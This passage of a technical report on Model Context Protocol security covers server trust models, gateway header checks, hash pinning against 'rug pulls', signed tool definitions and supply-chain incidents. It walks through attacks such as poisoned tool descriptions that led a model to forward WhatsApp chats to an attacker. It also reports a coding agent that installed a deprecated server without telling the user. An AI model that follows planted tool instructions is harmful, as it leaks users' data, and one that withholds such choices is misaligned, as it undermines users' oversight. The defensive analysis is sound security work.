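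The models date from 2024, and the origin tags are also outdated because they protect sampling. The Agentic AI Foundation lists sampling among the features that MCP deprecated in July 2026, so new software should avoid it.

In one set of results, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the attacker's server was the only one connected and 78.3% of the time when it was one of five. Each server a company admits gives a malicious server more to exploit, so refusing unneeded servers is a useful defence in itself.

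### Who should vouch for a server?

Metere's document can hold only one signature, so a mail provider with thousands of customers can't publish each customer's approval in it. Either every customer adds the provider's key to its trust root, or they all accept a common signer. Metere leaves that choice open. *Breaking the Protocol* compares three kinds of authority, which the table lists alongside a company's own trust root.

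| Model | Who can vouch | Who can revoke | If a thief steals a signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own trust root | Signers the company has chosen | The company, on its own hosts | The thief can vouch for servers to any company that accepts the key |
| Central authority | One organisation | The same organisation | The thief can certify a server for every client |
| Federation | Each member organisation | The member that issued the certificate, through a shared list | The thief can certify a server for every client that accepts that member |
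| Web of trust | Any participant | Each signer, for their own signatures | The thief can mislead everyone who relies on that signer |

A central authority makes revocation simple, but the theft of its key affects everyone, and the authority would have great power over which servers people can use. In a web of trust, participants vouch for one another and each client decides whose endorsements to accept. The theft of one key doesn't endanger the whole system, but an office worker would have to judge which signers to trust, and a warning about a stolen key might not reach everyone who relied on it.

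AttestMCP uses a federation in which makers of hosts, such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains, would each run a certificate authority and sign one another's keys. A client that trusts one authority could then accept certificates from the others. This avoids dependence on a single organisation, but an attacker could steal the key of the member with the weakest security and use it against the other members' customers.

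The members would share a list of revoked certificates. The proposed time limit for revoking a certificate is 4 hours in an emergency, such as a stolen package account, and 24 hours otherwise. Clients would get updates hourly, so a stolen key could remain usable for about five hours after someone reported the theft, on top of any time the owner took to notice it. The organisations that would have to meet these targets haven't agreed to them, and *Breaking the Protocol* acknowledges the burden on an ecosystem run largely by volunteers.

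The proposed identity checks are weak. A commercial server would get a certificate by proving through DNS that it controls its domain, and a look-alike server could do the same for its own domain.

A malicious server could also operate without a certificate, because clients would accept uncertified servers with a warning during the transition. A client warns the user if a certificate it has previously seen for a server disappears, but this doesn't help on first contact with a server that never had one. If most honest servers still had no certificate, users would soon learn to ignore the warning for uncertified servers.

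For an assistant with two servers, the company's own trust root seems the best choice. An employee can check the provider's key against the contract, and the company can revoke the key without relying on anyone else. A shared authority is more useful for individuals and for companies with hundreds of servers, if it checks more than control of a domain.

### Enforcement at a gateway

A company with 500 laptops would have to keep the trust root and allowlists current on each one. It could instead send all MCP traffic through a *gateway*, a program that sits between hosts and servers and applies one set of rules. GitHub's draft *MCP Gateway Specification* describes a gateway that provides access to several servers while keeping them isolated from one another. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* can require a minimum trust score for access to a tool, and it records whether a sensitive call is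 pending, approved or denied.

If a gateway sits between the laptop and the mail server, the laptop checks only the gateway's certificate, and the gateway has to check the mail server's. The gateway can't control traffic that doesn't pass through it, such as messages to an invoice reader that the assistant launches on the laptop.

The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so a gateway can't approve a connection once and let later calls through. As Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, explains, it has to check every request. The revision also makes this look easy. The Model Context Protocol changelog records that clients must now copy the method and the tool's name into HTTP headers, which come before the body of a request. Apart from its metadata, a search request looks like this:

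```http
POST / HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.mailprovider.example
Mcp-Name: search_mail
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_mail", "arguments": {"query": "invoice"}}}
```

The Agentic AI Foundation presents the headers as a way to route requests and apply policy without inspecting the body, but a request's header and body can name different tools. For example, malware on an employee's laptop could send a request with `search_mail` in the header and `delete_mailbox` in the body. A gateway that reads only the header would forward the request because `search_mail` is allowed, and a mail server that acts on the body would then delete the mailbox.

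A server that processes the body must reject any request whose headers don't match the body. The Model Context Protocol transport page specifies HTTP status 400 and the error code -32020, `HeaderMismatch`, for this rejection. A gateway that reads the body must also compare the two. A gateway that reads only headers relies on the server to make the comparison, so its allowlist is only as reliable as the server behind it.

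Servers that follow older versions of MCP are not required to make this comparison. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that a gateway whose rules rely on these headers reject requests that specify an older version or no version. Because the version header is only the client's claim, the gateway's operator should also find out which servers actually make the comparison.

Matching values can still be unsafe. A server can ask clients to copy tool arguments into headers too, such as a customer number that determines where a request goes. If the model took that number from a malicious email, the header and the body would both contain the wrong customer number. The specification forbids gateways and servers from trusting such values in security decisions and requires a check against the authenticated user's permissions.

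Headers are best kept for routing. A gateway that enforces a tool allowlist should read the body and compare it with the header, even though this takes more work. It also has to decode names before comparing them, because MCP lets clients encode unusual characters. A gateway that blocked only `delete_mailbox` might miss the encoded version of that name, while a closed allowlist would reject it as unknown.

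## How can a host notice that an approved tool has changed?

An allowlist identifies tools by name, but a server can keep the name `read_invoice` and replace everything else in the definition. Users normally approve a server once, while the host requests its tool list many times, and each reply can differ. A *rug pull* is a harmful change to a tool after the user has approved it. It lets an attacker show reviewers a clean definition and add tool poisoning later.

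The known examples of rug pulls come from researchers. *MCP rug pull* (2026), a page by PolicyLayer, which sells controls for MCP traffic, found no named victim of one on a production system as of April 2026.

### Two changes after approval

In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the attacker's server offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. The researchers connected it to Cursor alongside a genuine WhatsApp server. On the first launch, the user approved the tool with a harmless description. From the second launch, the server returned a description that contained instructions to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's recent chats. Cursor didn't notify the user of the change, and the model followed the new instructions without calling the fact tool.

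Cursor still asked the user to confirm each WhatsApp message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and a message that seemed to contain only "Hi". A long run of spaces pushed the chat history out of view to the right. Invariant Labs also notes that an attacker could send the poisoned description only to certain users or for a short time, which would make the attack hard to trace.

The second case, described in *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), was a flaw in Cursor itself. The attacker changed the command that launches a local server, not a tool definition. Cursor tied the user's approval to the name of an entry in the settings file. Anyone who could edit a shared project could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Every time the colleague opened the project, Cursor ran the new command without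 asking.

The flaw has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), and Tenable reports no exploitation before disclosure. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July 2025. Cursor now requires approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space.

In both cases, the software remembered that the user had approved something but didn't check whether it was still the same thing.

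### Checking definitions with a hash

Invariant Labs recommended in April 2025 that clients *pin* tools, meaning that they record a hash of the approved description and check it before use. A host could do this as follows:

1. Collect every field of the definition that the model will see, along with any that the host shows to the user or uses in its own decisions.
2. Put these fields into a *canonical form*, a single standard way of writing the same data.
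3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the result.
4. Store the hash with the approval, under the server's address and the tool's name. For a local server, store the full launch command instead of an address. Keep the approved text too, so that a reviewer can compare it with a later version.
5. Repeat the first three steps whenever the server sends its tool list, and compare the hashes before anything from the list reaches the model.
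6. If a hash differs, or a tool has no stored hash, withhold the new definition until somebody approves it.

The first step covers the tool's description, input schema and annotations. The server's general `instructions` and any skills need separate hashes because they reach the model outside the tool definitions.

Suppose the company approved this shortened definition of the invoice reader:

```json
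{
  "name": "read_invoice",
  "description": "Extract supplier, amount and bank account from a PDF invoice.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

After an update to its JSON library, the server might send the same definition with the fields in a different order:

```json
{
  "inputSchema": {
    "required": ["path"],
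    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "type": "object"
  },
  "description": "Extract supplier, amount and bank account from a PDF invoice.",
  "name": "read_invoice"
}
```

The order of fields in a JSON object has no meaning, so the canonical form sorts them alphabetically and removes the spaces and line breaks between them. Both definitions then become the same string, which starts with `{"description":"Extract supplier` and ends with `"name":"read_invoice"}`.

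Later, the developer releases a second version with one more entry under `properties`:

```json
"email_text": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Text of the email that the invoice came with"
}
```

| What the server sends | Hash of the raw text | Hash of the canonical form | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, as approved | Same | Same | Uses the tool |
| Version 1, reordered | Different | Same | Uses the tool |
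| Version 2 | Different | Different | Withholds version 2 and asks for approval |

A host that hashed only the tool's main description would miss the second version, because the description hasn't changed. The new argument might help the invoice reader identify suppliers, or might be a way to collect the company's email. The hash can't show which, so a person has to decide.

The canonical form must not remove differences that matter. Metere sorts the members of lists as well as the fields in his signed server document, which works because the order of those lists has no meaning. Order can matter in tool schemas, because the July 2026 revision allows any keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, including `prefixItems`, which gives a separate rule for each position in a list. A host should therefore leave lists in their original order, even if this causes an occasional unnecessary alarm.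 It should also leave text inside quotation marks unchanged.

The program that stores a hash and the program that checks it must also use the same canonical form. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a scanner that removed leading and trailing spaces from descriptions before hashing them. When Bharti recomputed the hashes without this step, he got 34 false alarms.

### When to check

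A changed definition can't affect the model until the host fetches it and adds it to the context, so the host should check it between those two steps. A check only at startup would have caught the WhatsApp attack, but it would miss a server that changes its definitions after startup.

A `toolsListChanged` notification is a good reason to fetch the tool list early. But an attacker who runs a server can choose not to send one, so a host should never treat the lack of a notification as evidence that nothing has changed.

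Each tool list must also carry a lifetime, called `ttlMs` in the Model Context Protocol changelog, and a lifetime of an hour can delay detection by that long. The delay doesn't expose the model to new text, because the model keeps reading the approved copy, but the mail server may already be handling calls differently. A `tools/call` request contains no hash of the definition the client read, so the server can't check which version the model was following. Metere's list of attacks on MCP includes a deliberate form of this mismatch, in which a server changes a tool's requirements between the listing and the call.

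A second required field, `cacheScope`, indicates whether a shared gateway may store the list for several users. With a `public` list, a gateway could check one copy for all 500 laptops in a company, but if it skipped the check, a poisoned copy would reach every laptop.

The revision also recommends that servers return their tools in the same order each time, mainly to make caching more efficient. A stable order reduces false alarms for a host that hashes the whole list. Hashing each tool separately is still better, because servers don't have to follow the recommendation and may show different tools to employees with different permissions. Separate hashes also let the reviewer see which tool changed.

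### Signed definitions and renewed consent

A hash shows that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, proposed by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, adds the provider's digital signature. The provider signs the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions together. Each version is supposed to be *immutable*, so any change requires a new version number and a new signature. The client checks the signature and then compares the definition with the one the user approved:

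| What the client receives | What the client does |
|---|---|
| A definition with an invalid signature | Rejects it |
| A tool it hasn't seen before | Asks the user |
| The approved version, unchanged | Accepts it |
| The approved version number with different content | Logs possible tampering and asks the user |
| A newer version | Asks the user |
| An older version | Logs a warning and follows local policy |

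If the invoice reader's developer adds `email_text` in version 1.1, every user gets a request to approve it. Signing tool definitions prevents an intruder who controls a remote server but not the signing key from publishing a new definition, which a hash alone wouldn't do. The client still needs a reliable way to learn which key belongs to the provider.

Two of these rules look too lenient. If the signature is valid but the content has changed under the same version number, the key holder has signed two texts that should have been identical. Refusing the definition would fit the idea of immutable versions better than asking the user. For older versions, the published pseudocode has only a comment where the policy decision should be. If a developer copied it without adding that decision, the host would accept the older version and store it as approved, so an attacker could bring back a signed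 definition with a flaw that the provider had since fixed.

Signatures also don't stop a malicious provider, who can sign the harmful version. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the rug pull with a wallpaper tool whose provider changes the server's code to search the user's documents and upload financial files, but leaves the version number at 1.0. A signed definition doesn't reveal this because the definition hasn't changed. ETDI also allows the definition to include a hash of the formal description of the API behind the tool. That would expose a change in the API's interface, but the wallpaper tool could upload files without changing the interface.

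ETDI has an optional second layer, a *policy engine* that decides whether to permit each call. The decision can depend on, for example, which file the tool is trying to open or which tools ran before it. The engine could block the wallpaper tool's search, but only if every file access goes through it.

The paper argues that the design is secure but doesn't measure how many attacks it stops or how much delay it adds. The team behind the design built a working version, and PyPI's *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security* states that existing servers work with it unchanged. But those servers have no signatures, so each client must decide whether to hide their tools, show a warning or block them.

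### How often do definitions change?

If honest developers change their tools often, users will see many requests for renewed approval and may stop reading them. *MCP-38* lists this *consent fatigue* as a threat.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) provides the most direct figures on how many tools change, based on a comparison of successive versions of MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. These percentages cover the whole period between the first and latest versions, so they don't show how many changes a user would see in a month.

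Two larger studies used the official MCP Registry, which doesn't store tool definitions, so they measured changes to a server's registry entry, such as its short description, packages or address. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 8,900 servers that had published more than one version by August 2026. The description, packages or address had changed in 51.1% of them, and half of those first changed on the day of publication. The study also found that 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. A host should therefore pin the server's address as well as its tools.

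Bharti tracked the whole registry for 89 days ending 28 July 2026, including servers that never published a second version. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way, and 3.3% had a new description. If tools changed as often as registry entries, a user with 20 servers would have two or three changed servers to review each month. The true number could well be higher, because the registry limits its descriptions to 100 characters, while a server may publish long descriptions for dozens of tools.

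Nearly all of these changes are probably harmless. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and found no obvious tool poisoning. However, his scanner could extract tool definitions from only about a third of the repositories and would miss disguised instructions. A user who approves every change without reading it will therefore almost always be right, which makes the habit hard to break.

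Hashing takes so little computing time that a host can check every tool definition, not just those from the servers that change most, and save human attention for the definitions that differ. In Bharti's data, 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes. But when he tested choosing which descriptions to review again by past changes, reviewing the 5% of servers with the most earlier changes caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next.

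A company can reduce the number of approval prompts by having an administrator review each change once and send the new hash to every laptop. The review is easier if the host highlights what changed instead of showing the whole definition again. Until the change is approved, the host can keep giving the model the old text, provided the server still accepts calls in the old form. Automatically accepting small edits is risky, because one added sentence is enough for an attack.

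### What a matching hash leaves open

The hash covers the tool's definition, not the program that runs when the model calls it. The mail provider could start keeping extra copies of attachments or omitting certain messages from search results without changing the definition of `search_mail`. PolicyLayer describes servers that behave normally until a certain date or a set number of calls, then switch to harmful code.

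A server's version number is not reliable evidence of whether its tools have changed. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. The responses of seven tools changed, while every recorded server version stayed the same. A different response doesn't prove that the code changed, since the data behind a tool can change too. Another tool, which lists the folders a server may open, gave a new answer only because the researchers' computer had changed.

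Pinning the approved package narrows this gap for the invoice reader, but not for the mail server, whose code stays with the provider.

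## What supply-chain checks can be made before a server is installed?

Pinning keeps the invoice reader as it was when the company approved it. If the package was already malicious then, pinning preserves the malware, so the company has to examine a server before installing it. Incidents from 2025 and 2026 show which checks would have helped.

### An impostor on npm

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their own software, put the code of an MCP server on GitHub but did not publish the server on npm. A developer with the account "phanpak" copied the code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. The early versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, had one extra line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer's own domain.

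Koi, a software security company, found the line after its monitoring system flagged the new version, and called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

Nobody knows how many emails he received. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that a fifth of them were in active use, at about 300 organisations, which would mean 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives 1,643 downloads in total and dates the first upload to 15 September. If that date is right, all the clean versions appeared within two days, which leaves little time for the package to become part of developers' daily work, as Koi says it did.

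The simplest and most effective check would have been to look at Postmark's website, which links to its official tools; the npm package was not among them. Pinning an earlier version would also have avoided the extra line of code. Hashing the tool definitions would not have caught it, because according to Koi nothing else changed.

### A flaw at a hosting service

Smithery, one of the listing sites that accepted a server openly labelled as malicious in 2025, also hosts servers for their developers. A developer supplies a GitHub repository with the code and a settings file, and Smithery builds and runs the server on rented machines. In June 2025 GitGuardian, a company that specialises in leaked credentials, found that the settings file could make Smithery build from a folder outside the repository. Its researchers chose the parent folder, which was the home directory of the account that ran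 the builds, and had the build send them the directory's contents.

One file held an access token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran the hosted servers. Smithery needed the token to store finished container images, but the token also let its holder run commands on any machine in Smithery's account. The account contained 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers. GitGuardian recorded the traffic to one of these servers and found a customer's API key in it.

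GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token on 14 June and completed its fix on 15 June. There was no evidence that an attacker had already exploited the flaw.

A customer could not have discovered this flaw before connecting, because the server's address, certificate and tool definitions could all have been in order. Smithery could have prevented the breach by checking the folder path, or limited it by using a token with fewer permissions. Customers could only have reduced their losses, for example by choosing servers that accept short-lived OAuth tokens, though GitGuardian notes that most servers use long-lived API keys.

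### A hijacked release

An attacker took over the npm package `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, a genuine MCP server, on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, which is based on a report by the security company CloudSEK. The attacker could already change the project's main branch on GitHub, perhaps because of malware on a developer's machine. They edited the release script to run on any change to that branch, and 14 minutes later rewrote it to publish without human involvement.

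The first malicious release was broken and could not be installed. The second, 0.2.21, remained the latest version for just under 36 minutes. When a user launched the server, one line in a 99-kilobyte file started a chain of programs, the last of which gave the attacker remote control of the machine. CloudSEK found no evidence that any organisation had been successfully compromised.

GitHub's build service had produced the release in the normal way, so its signed record of origin was valid and correctly listed the attacker's commit (a saved change to the code). The release would have passed a check of that record. A company that waited a day before accepting new versions would not have installed 0.2.21, and a trial run in isolation might have exposed the remote connection.

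### Ten checks for the invoice reader

Each check on the invoice reader covers something that the others leave out:

| Check | What a good result shows | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name and source | This is the package its developer points to | A hijacked release under the right name |
| Fixed version and lockfile | Every laptop installs the same versions | A version that was malicious from the start |
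| Artifact hash | The file is identical to the one the company reviewed | Malware the reviewer missed |
| Publisher signature | The holder of a certain key or account signed the file | A thief using that account |
| Build provenance | A certain repository and build process produced the file | Malicious code in that repository |
| Software bill of materials | The package contains these listed components | A harmful line in the server's own code |
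| Vulnerability and definition scan | The scanner recognised no known flaw or attack | New malware and reworded poisoning |
| Trial run in isolation | The server behaved well during the trial | Code that waits for a date or a special invoice |
| Recorded approval | A named person accepted this exact version | A careless review |
| Revocation and update | The company can find and replace a bad version | Theft before anyone notices |

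### Name, version and hash

The employee should take the package name from the developer's website or documentation, not from a search result. The MCP Registry's ownership proofs help link a name to an account, but the employee still has to know which account is the right one.

AI coding agents now often choose packages themselves. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes Glow Labs' research on session transcripts in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently taken the server's name from its training data. One agent, asked to set up a GitHub server, chose an old example from Anthropic that no longer receives security fixes instead of GitHub's own server. Another looked its choice up on npm, read that the package was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling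 the user. Glow Labs looked only at sessions involving deprecated servers, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents choose one. The finding is still a good reason to let a person choose the package name.

A release under the correct package name can also be malicious. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three malicious versions of `@postman/postman-mcp-server`, the MCP server of the API company Postman, from a wave of attacks in November 2025.

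The company should therefore fix the version as well. Many setup guides launch a server with `npx`, which can fetch the newest version if the command doesn't specify one. Adding `@1.0.0` to the package name fixes the invoice reader itself but not the other packages it loads. Developers usually accept a range of versions for each of those, so two laptops can end up with different code. A *lockfile* records the exact version of every package, along with its hash. The entry for the invoice reader might look like this:

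```json
"node_modules/@example-dev/invoice-reader": {
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "integrity": "sha512-(base64 text)"
}
```

The administrator installs the packages with `npm ci`, which follows the lockfile exactly and fails if a file's hash doesn't match the one recorded there. The host then launches the installed copy and no longer needs `npx`.

Packages can also run scripts during installation. npm can turn these off, but GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) reports that even with scripts off, a dependency fetched directly from a Git repository can include a settings file that makes npm run a different program in place of `git`. The option `--allow-git=none` blocks such dependencies, but npm left them allowed by default to avoid breaking existing projects. Xakep's *GitHub внедряет двухфакторную аутентификацию для публикации пакетов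 в npm* (2026) reports similar options for packages from local files, local folders and other web addresses.

Waiting before installing a new release takes almost no effort and works surprisingly well. In October 2026, researchers detected a malicious release of a development kit for Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents, about 11 minutes after publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). A one-day wait would have avoided both that release and the dforge one. It would not have avoided the harmful version of `postmark-mcp`, because the advisory, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared nine days after that version. Waiting also delays security fixes, so an administrator needs a way to approve an urgent one early.

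### Signatures and provenance

A hash doesn't identify the publisher. A digital signature can, but a developer who signs with one private key for years has to protect it for years. *Sigstore*, an open-source signing system, avoids this by using a new key for each release:

1. The developer's release script runs on GitHub Actions and receives a token from GitHub that identifies the repository and the script.
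2. The script creates a temporary key pair. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for a few minutes.
3. The script signs the package's hash and discards the private key.
4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log from which nobody can quietly remove entries.
5. The user's software checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and compares the identity with the one it expects.

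The comparison in the last step is essential because an attacker can get a perfectly valid Sigstore signature for their own repository.

*The Update Framework* (TUF) protects the lists of keys and current versions that update software relies on. The publisher divides the signing among several keys, keeps the most important ones offline and puts an expiry date on each list. A client can then reject an old list that somebody has substituted for the current one, and the publisher can replace a stolen key without starting again. Metere's signed server document doesn't let a client detect this kind of substitution. Sigstore distributes its root keys through TUF.

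*Build provenance* is a signed record of the repository, commit and build process behind a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for producing and checking these records. On npm, provenance is used with *trusted publishing*. Datadog Security Labs explains that the developer registers a repository and its release script with npm, which then gives that script short-lived permission to publish. The developer no longer has to store a permanent publishing password that somebody could steal.

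Provenance works well against an attacker who has stolen only an npm account. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes three malicious releases of a memory plugin for AI agents. The account that published them had also published genuine versions, but the malicious ones lacked the usual reference to a Git commit, which suggested that the project's normal build had not produced them. A company that required provenance from that build would have refused all three.

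An attacker who gets inside the build defeats the provenance check. SLSA (2026) analyses an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attacker proposed a change from a copy of the project, and GitHub's automation ran code from it. The code planted malicious files in a cache that the genuine release script later used. During the next release, those files read the script's identity token from memory and used it to publish 84 malicious packages directly to npm. The packages' provenance named the correct repository and release script.

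npm used to identify a trusted repository only by its name, which could change hands just as a GitHub username in the MCP Registry can. If a developer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could create one under the old name and publish new versions of the package with valid provenance. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages and tested the attack on one of its own packages. Since October, npm has tied each new configuration to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful release. GitHub hasn't said whether this also covers developers who published before the change.

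For a small package, the company can compare the published files with the source code at the commit named in the provenance. A mismatch is suspicious even if every signature is valid. This check would have exposed `postmark-mcp` if the reviewer had compared the package with Postmark's own repository.

Docker builds some of the servers in its MCP catalogue itself, which makes the comparison unnecessary for them. According to Docker (2025), each of these servers' entries specifies a Git commit by its hash. A commit's hash changes if its contents do, whereas a branch name such as `main` always refers to the latest code, and a repository's owner can move a tag to a different commit. Each night, a program checks for newer commits and proposes an update for review. Users of these servers depend on Docker's build system and signing key as well as on the developer.

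### Bills of materials and scanners

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, with their versions. If a PDF library turns out to be malicious, the company can search its SBOMs and see within minutes that the invoice reader uses that library. Container images can carry an SBOM as an attachment. npm has no standard way to attach one, but an administrator can generate one from the lockfile. An SBOM wouldn't have helped with `postmark-mcp` or dforge, since both attackers put their code in the server itself.

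A vulnerability scanner compares the components with lists of known flaws and malicious packages, so it finds only problems that somebody has reported. When CloudSEK published its report, 11 days after the dforge attack, neither OSV nor GitHub's database had an advisory on the attack. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) covers eight malicious packages, some of which also had no advisory. The old example servers that coding agents keep installing have four serious flaws with no entry in CVE, the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities. One of these flaws lets a prompt injection run any command on the user's machine. A scanner may also miss such a server entirely, because a server that starts through `npx` doesn't appear in any project's list of dependencies.

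Other scanners look for poisoned tool definitions. In Li and colleagues' tests, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard missed most hand-written attack texts and almost all automatically optimised ones, though it might do better with a newer model.

A scanner's false-alarm rate matters just as much. Kraishan found no obvious tool poisoning in a search of 14,353 servers, so almost all published servers are probably harmless. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of harmless servers, it would raise more than 140 false alarms on a collection of that size, and a reviewer might check them all without finding an attack. A company choosing a scanner should ask for both rates, measured on samples the vendor didn't select.

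Docker has the AI agents Claude Code and OpenAI Codex review each update to its catalogue. They look at what the code does, which could expose a line like the one in `postmark-mcp`. The code might contain instructions to the agents, so Docker runs them without direct internet access, secrets or permission to change the code. People make the final decision. Docker says the agents have found security-related mistakes but nothing malicious. This doesn't show how many attacks they would catch, since there may have been none to find.

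Scanning definitions can be dangerous. A local server normally publishes its definitions only while it is running, so a scanner has to launch the program to read them. The dforge malware would have started at that moment. The scan should therefore be done in the same isolated environment as the trial run.

### Trial run, approval and updates

For a trial run, the administrator sets up a separate virtual machine with sample invoices, a decoy password file and no real accounts. The isolation has to begin before the installation, because the Tensorlake malware ran while npm was installing the package. The administrator then launches the server, has it read several invoices and records which files it opens and which addresses it tries to contact, which should be none if the invoice reader works offline.

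Checking a server before installation can easily expose crude malware. JFrog's *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* describes servers that gave an attacker remote control as soon as they started. They had 1,600 downloads in total, even though their README files mentioned both the ability to run commands and the automatic connection.

`postmark-mcp` added a blind copy to ordinary emails, so it needed to contact only Postmark's own service, and watching the network would not have been enough to expose it. A tester would have had to send a message to a test account and inspect the message's full list of recipients.

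If the invoice reader passes, the administrator records what the company approved:

```json
{
  "package": "@example-dev/invoice-reader",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "packageHash": "sha512-(base64 text)",
  "lockfileHash": "sha256-(base64 text)",
  "sourceCommit": "(commit hash)",
  "definitionsHash": "sha256-(base64 text)",
  "mayRead": ["invoices folder"],
  "mayContact": [],
  "approvedBy": "(administrator's name)",
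  "reviewAgainBy": "2027-05-31"
}
```

The host can enforce the hashes, and the operating system can enforce the limits on files and network addresses. The review date matters because a pinned version keeps its old vulnerabilities. An update should go through the same checks, though the reviewer can focus on what changed since the approved version.

The company also needs a list of the laptops that have each server, because removing a package from npm doesn't remove installed copies. The package's owner may be unable to remove it, because npm lets an owner withdraw an established package only if it has no other owners, no other public package depends on it, and it had fewer than 300 downloads in the previous week. Help Net Security reported that one of the deprecated example servers had 185,239 downloads in a week.

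After a malicious release, the administrator has to remove the server and replace every password and token it could have read. The Tensorlake malware watched the GitHub tokens it had stolen and, under certain conditions, could erase the user's home directory when someone revoked one. It is therefore safer to disconnect an infected laptop and stop the malware before revoking the tokens.

### How MCP servers differ from ordinary packages

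An MCP server's descriptions can steer the model, whereas an ordinary package's help text doesn't usually affect how the software runs. A reviewer therefore has to read tool descriptions, argument descriptions and default values as carefully as the code. A server can also assemble its descriptions while it runs or download them from elsewhere, so the reviewer should check the definitions the server sends during a trial run and store their hash.

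Malicious packages can also install an MCP server that nobody chose. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) analyses npm packages whose names imitated those of popular tools such as `claude-code`. The packages stole credentials, installed a malicious MCP server and registered it with coding assistants such as Cursor. A company that checks only the servers its employees request would miss this server, so the host should also refuse any new entry in its settings that lacks a recorded approval.

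The company can check much less about the mail server because there is nothing to install. It can still verify the address, hash the definitions, send test messages and ask for an independent audit of the provider's release process. If a hosting service such as Smithery runs the server, the company also depends on that service and its cloud provider.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) suggests a partial solution for remote servers. Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, which shields it from the machine's operator and produces a signed measurement of the software that started. A client could refuse to send data to a server with an unexpected measurement. To know which measurement to expect, the company would need the provider's code or a statement from an auditor who had examined it. The environment also doesn't fix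 flaws in the program it runs.

### What CoSAI and OWASP ask for

A paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends nearly every check in the chain. Staff from Google, Anthropic, IBM and other companies contributed to it. Developers should supply signatures and an SBOM. Companies should verify signatures before installation, pin dependencies by hash, scan for vulnerabilities, keep a list of approved servers and be able to return to an earlier version. The paper also recommends *reproducible builds*, in which anyone who builds the same source code gets an identical file. For trial runs and everyday use, it warns against relying on ordinary containers as a strong security boundary and recommends stronger isolation.

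The MCP Top 10 from OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, lists risks, so it is more useful for identifying threats than for planning an installation. The 2025 edition has separate entries for supply-chain attacks and dependency tampering, tool poisoning, and *shadow servers*, which run without the company's approval. CoSAI treats supply-chain compromise as a conventional threat but classifies look-alike names and shadow servers as specific to MCP. CoSAI also anticipated that a model might invent or confuse a server's name, months before Glow Labs documented agents choosing outdated packages from memory.

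CoSAI presents its measures as requirements without ranking them, which is a problem for a company with one administrator. Its rule against unsigned code would also exclude the invoice reader if the independent developer doesn't sign releases. The company could meet the rule by storing its reviewed copy in a private package repository and signing that copy with its own key. The laptops would then accept only packages with the company's signature, and a new release on npm would not reach them until the administrator had checked it.

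## How can a tool's output be verified?

Even an approved copy of the invoice reader can misread an invoice, and the company's signature on the package doesn't cover anything the program produces later. Checking a result raises four separate questions:

| Question | Check for the mail server | Check for the invoice reader |
|---|---|---|
| Did the result come from this server? | TLS certificate, or the provider's signature on the result | The client launched the approved program itself |
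| Did anyone alter it on the way? | TLS as far as the first gateway, a signature beyond that | The result never leaves the laptop, so only software on the laptop could alter it |
| Does it have the promised form? | Output schema | Output schema |
| Is it true? | Confirmation from the email's recipient | Comparison with the invoice |

### Output schemas

If a tool definition includes an output schema, the server must return structured data that conforms to it, and the Model Context Protocol recommends that clients validate the data against it. A program can do this without a model.

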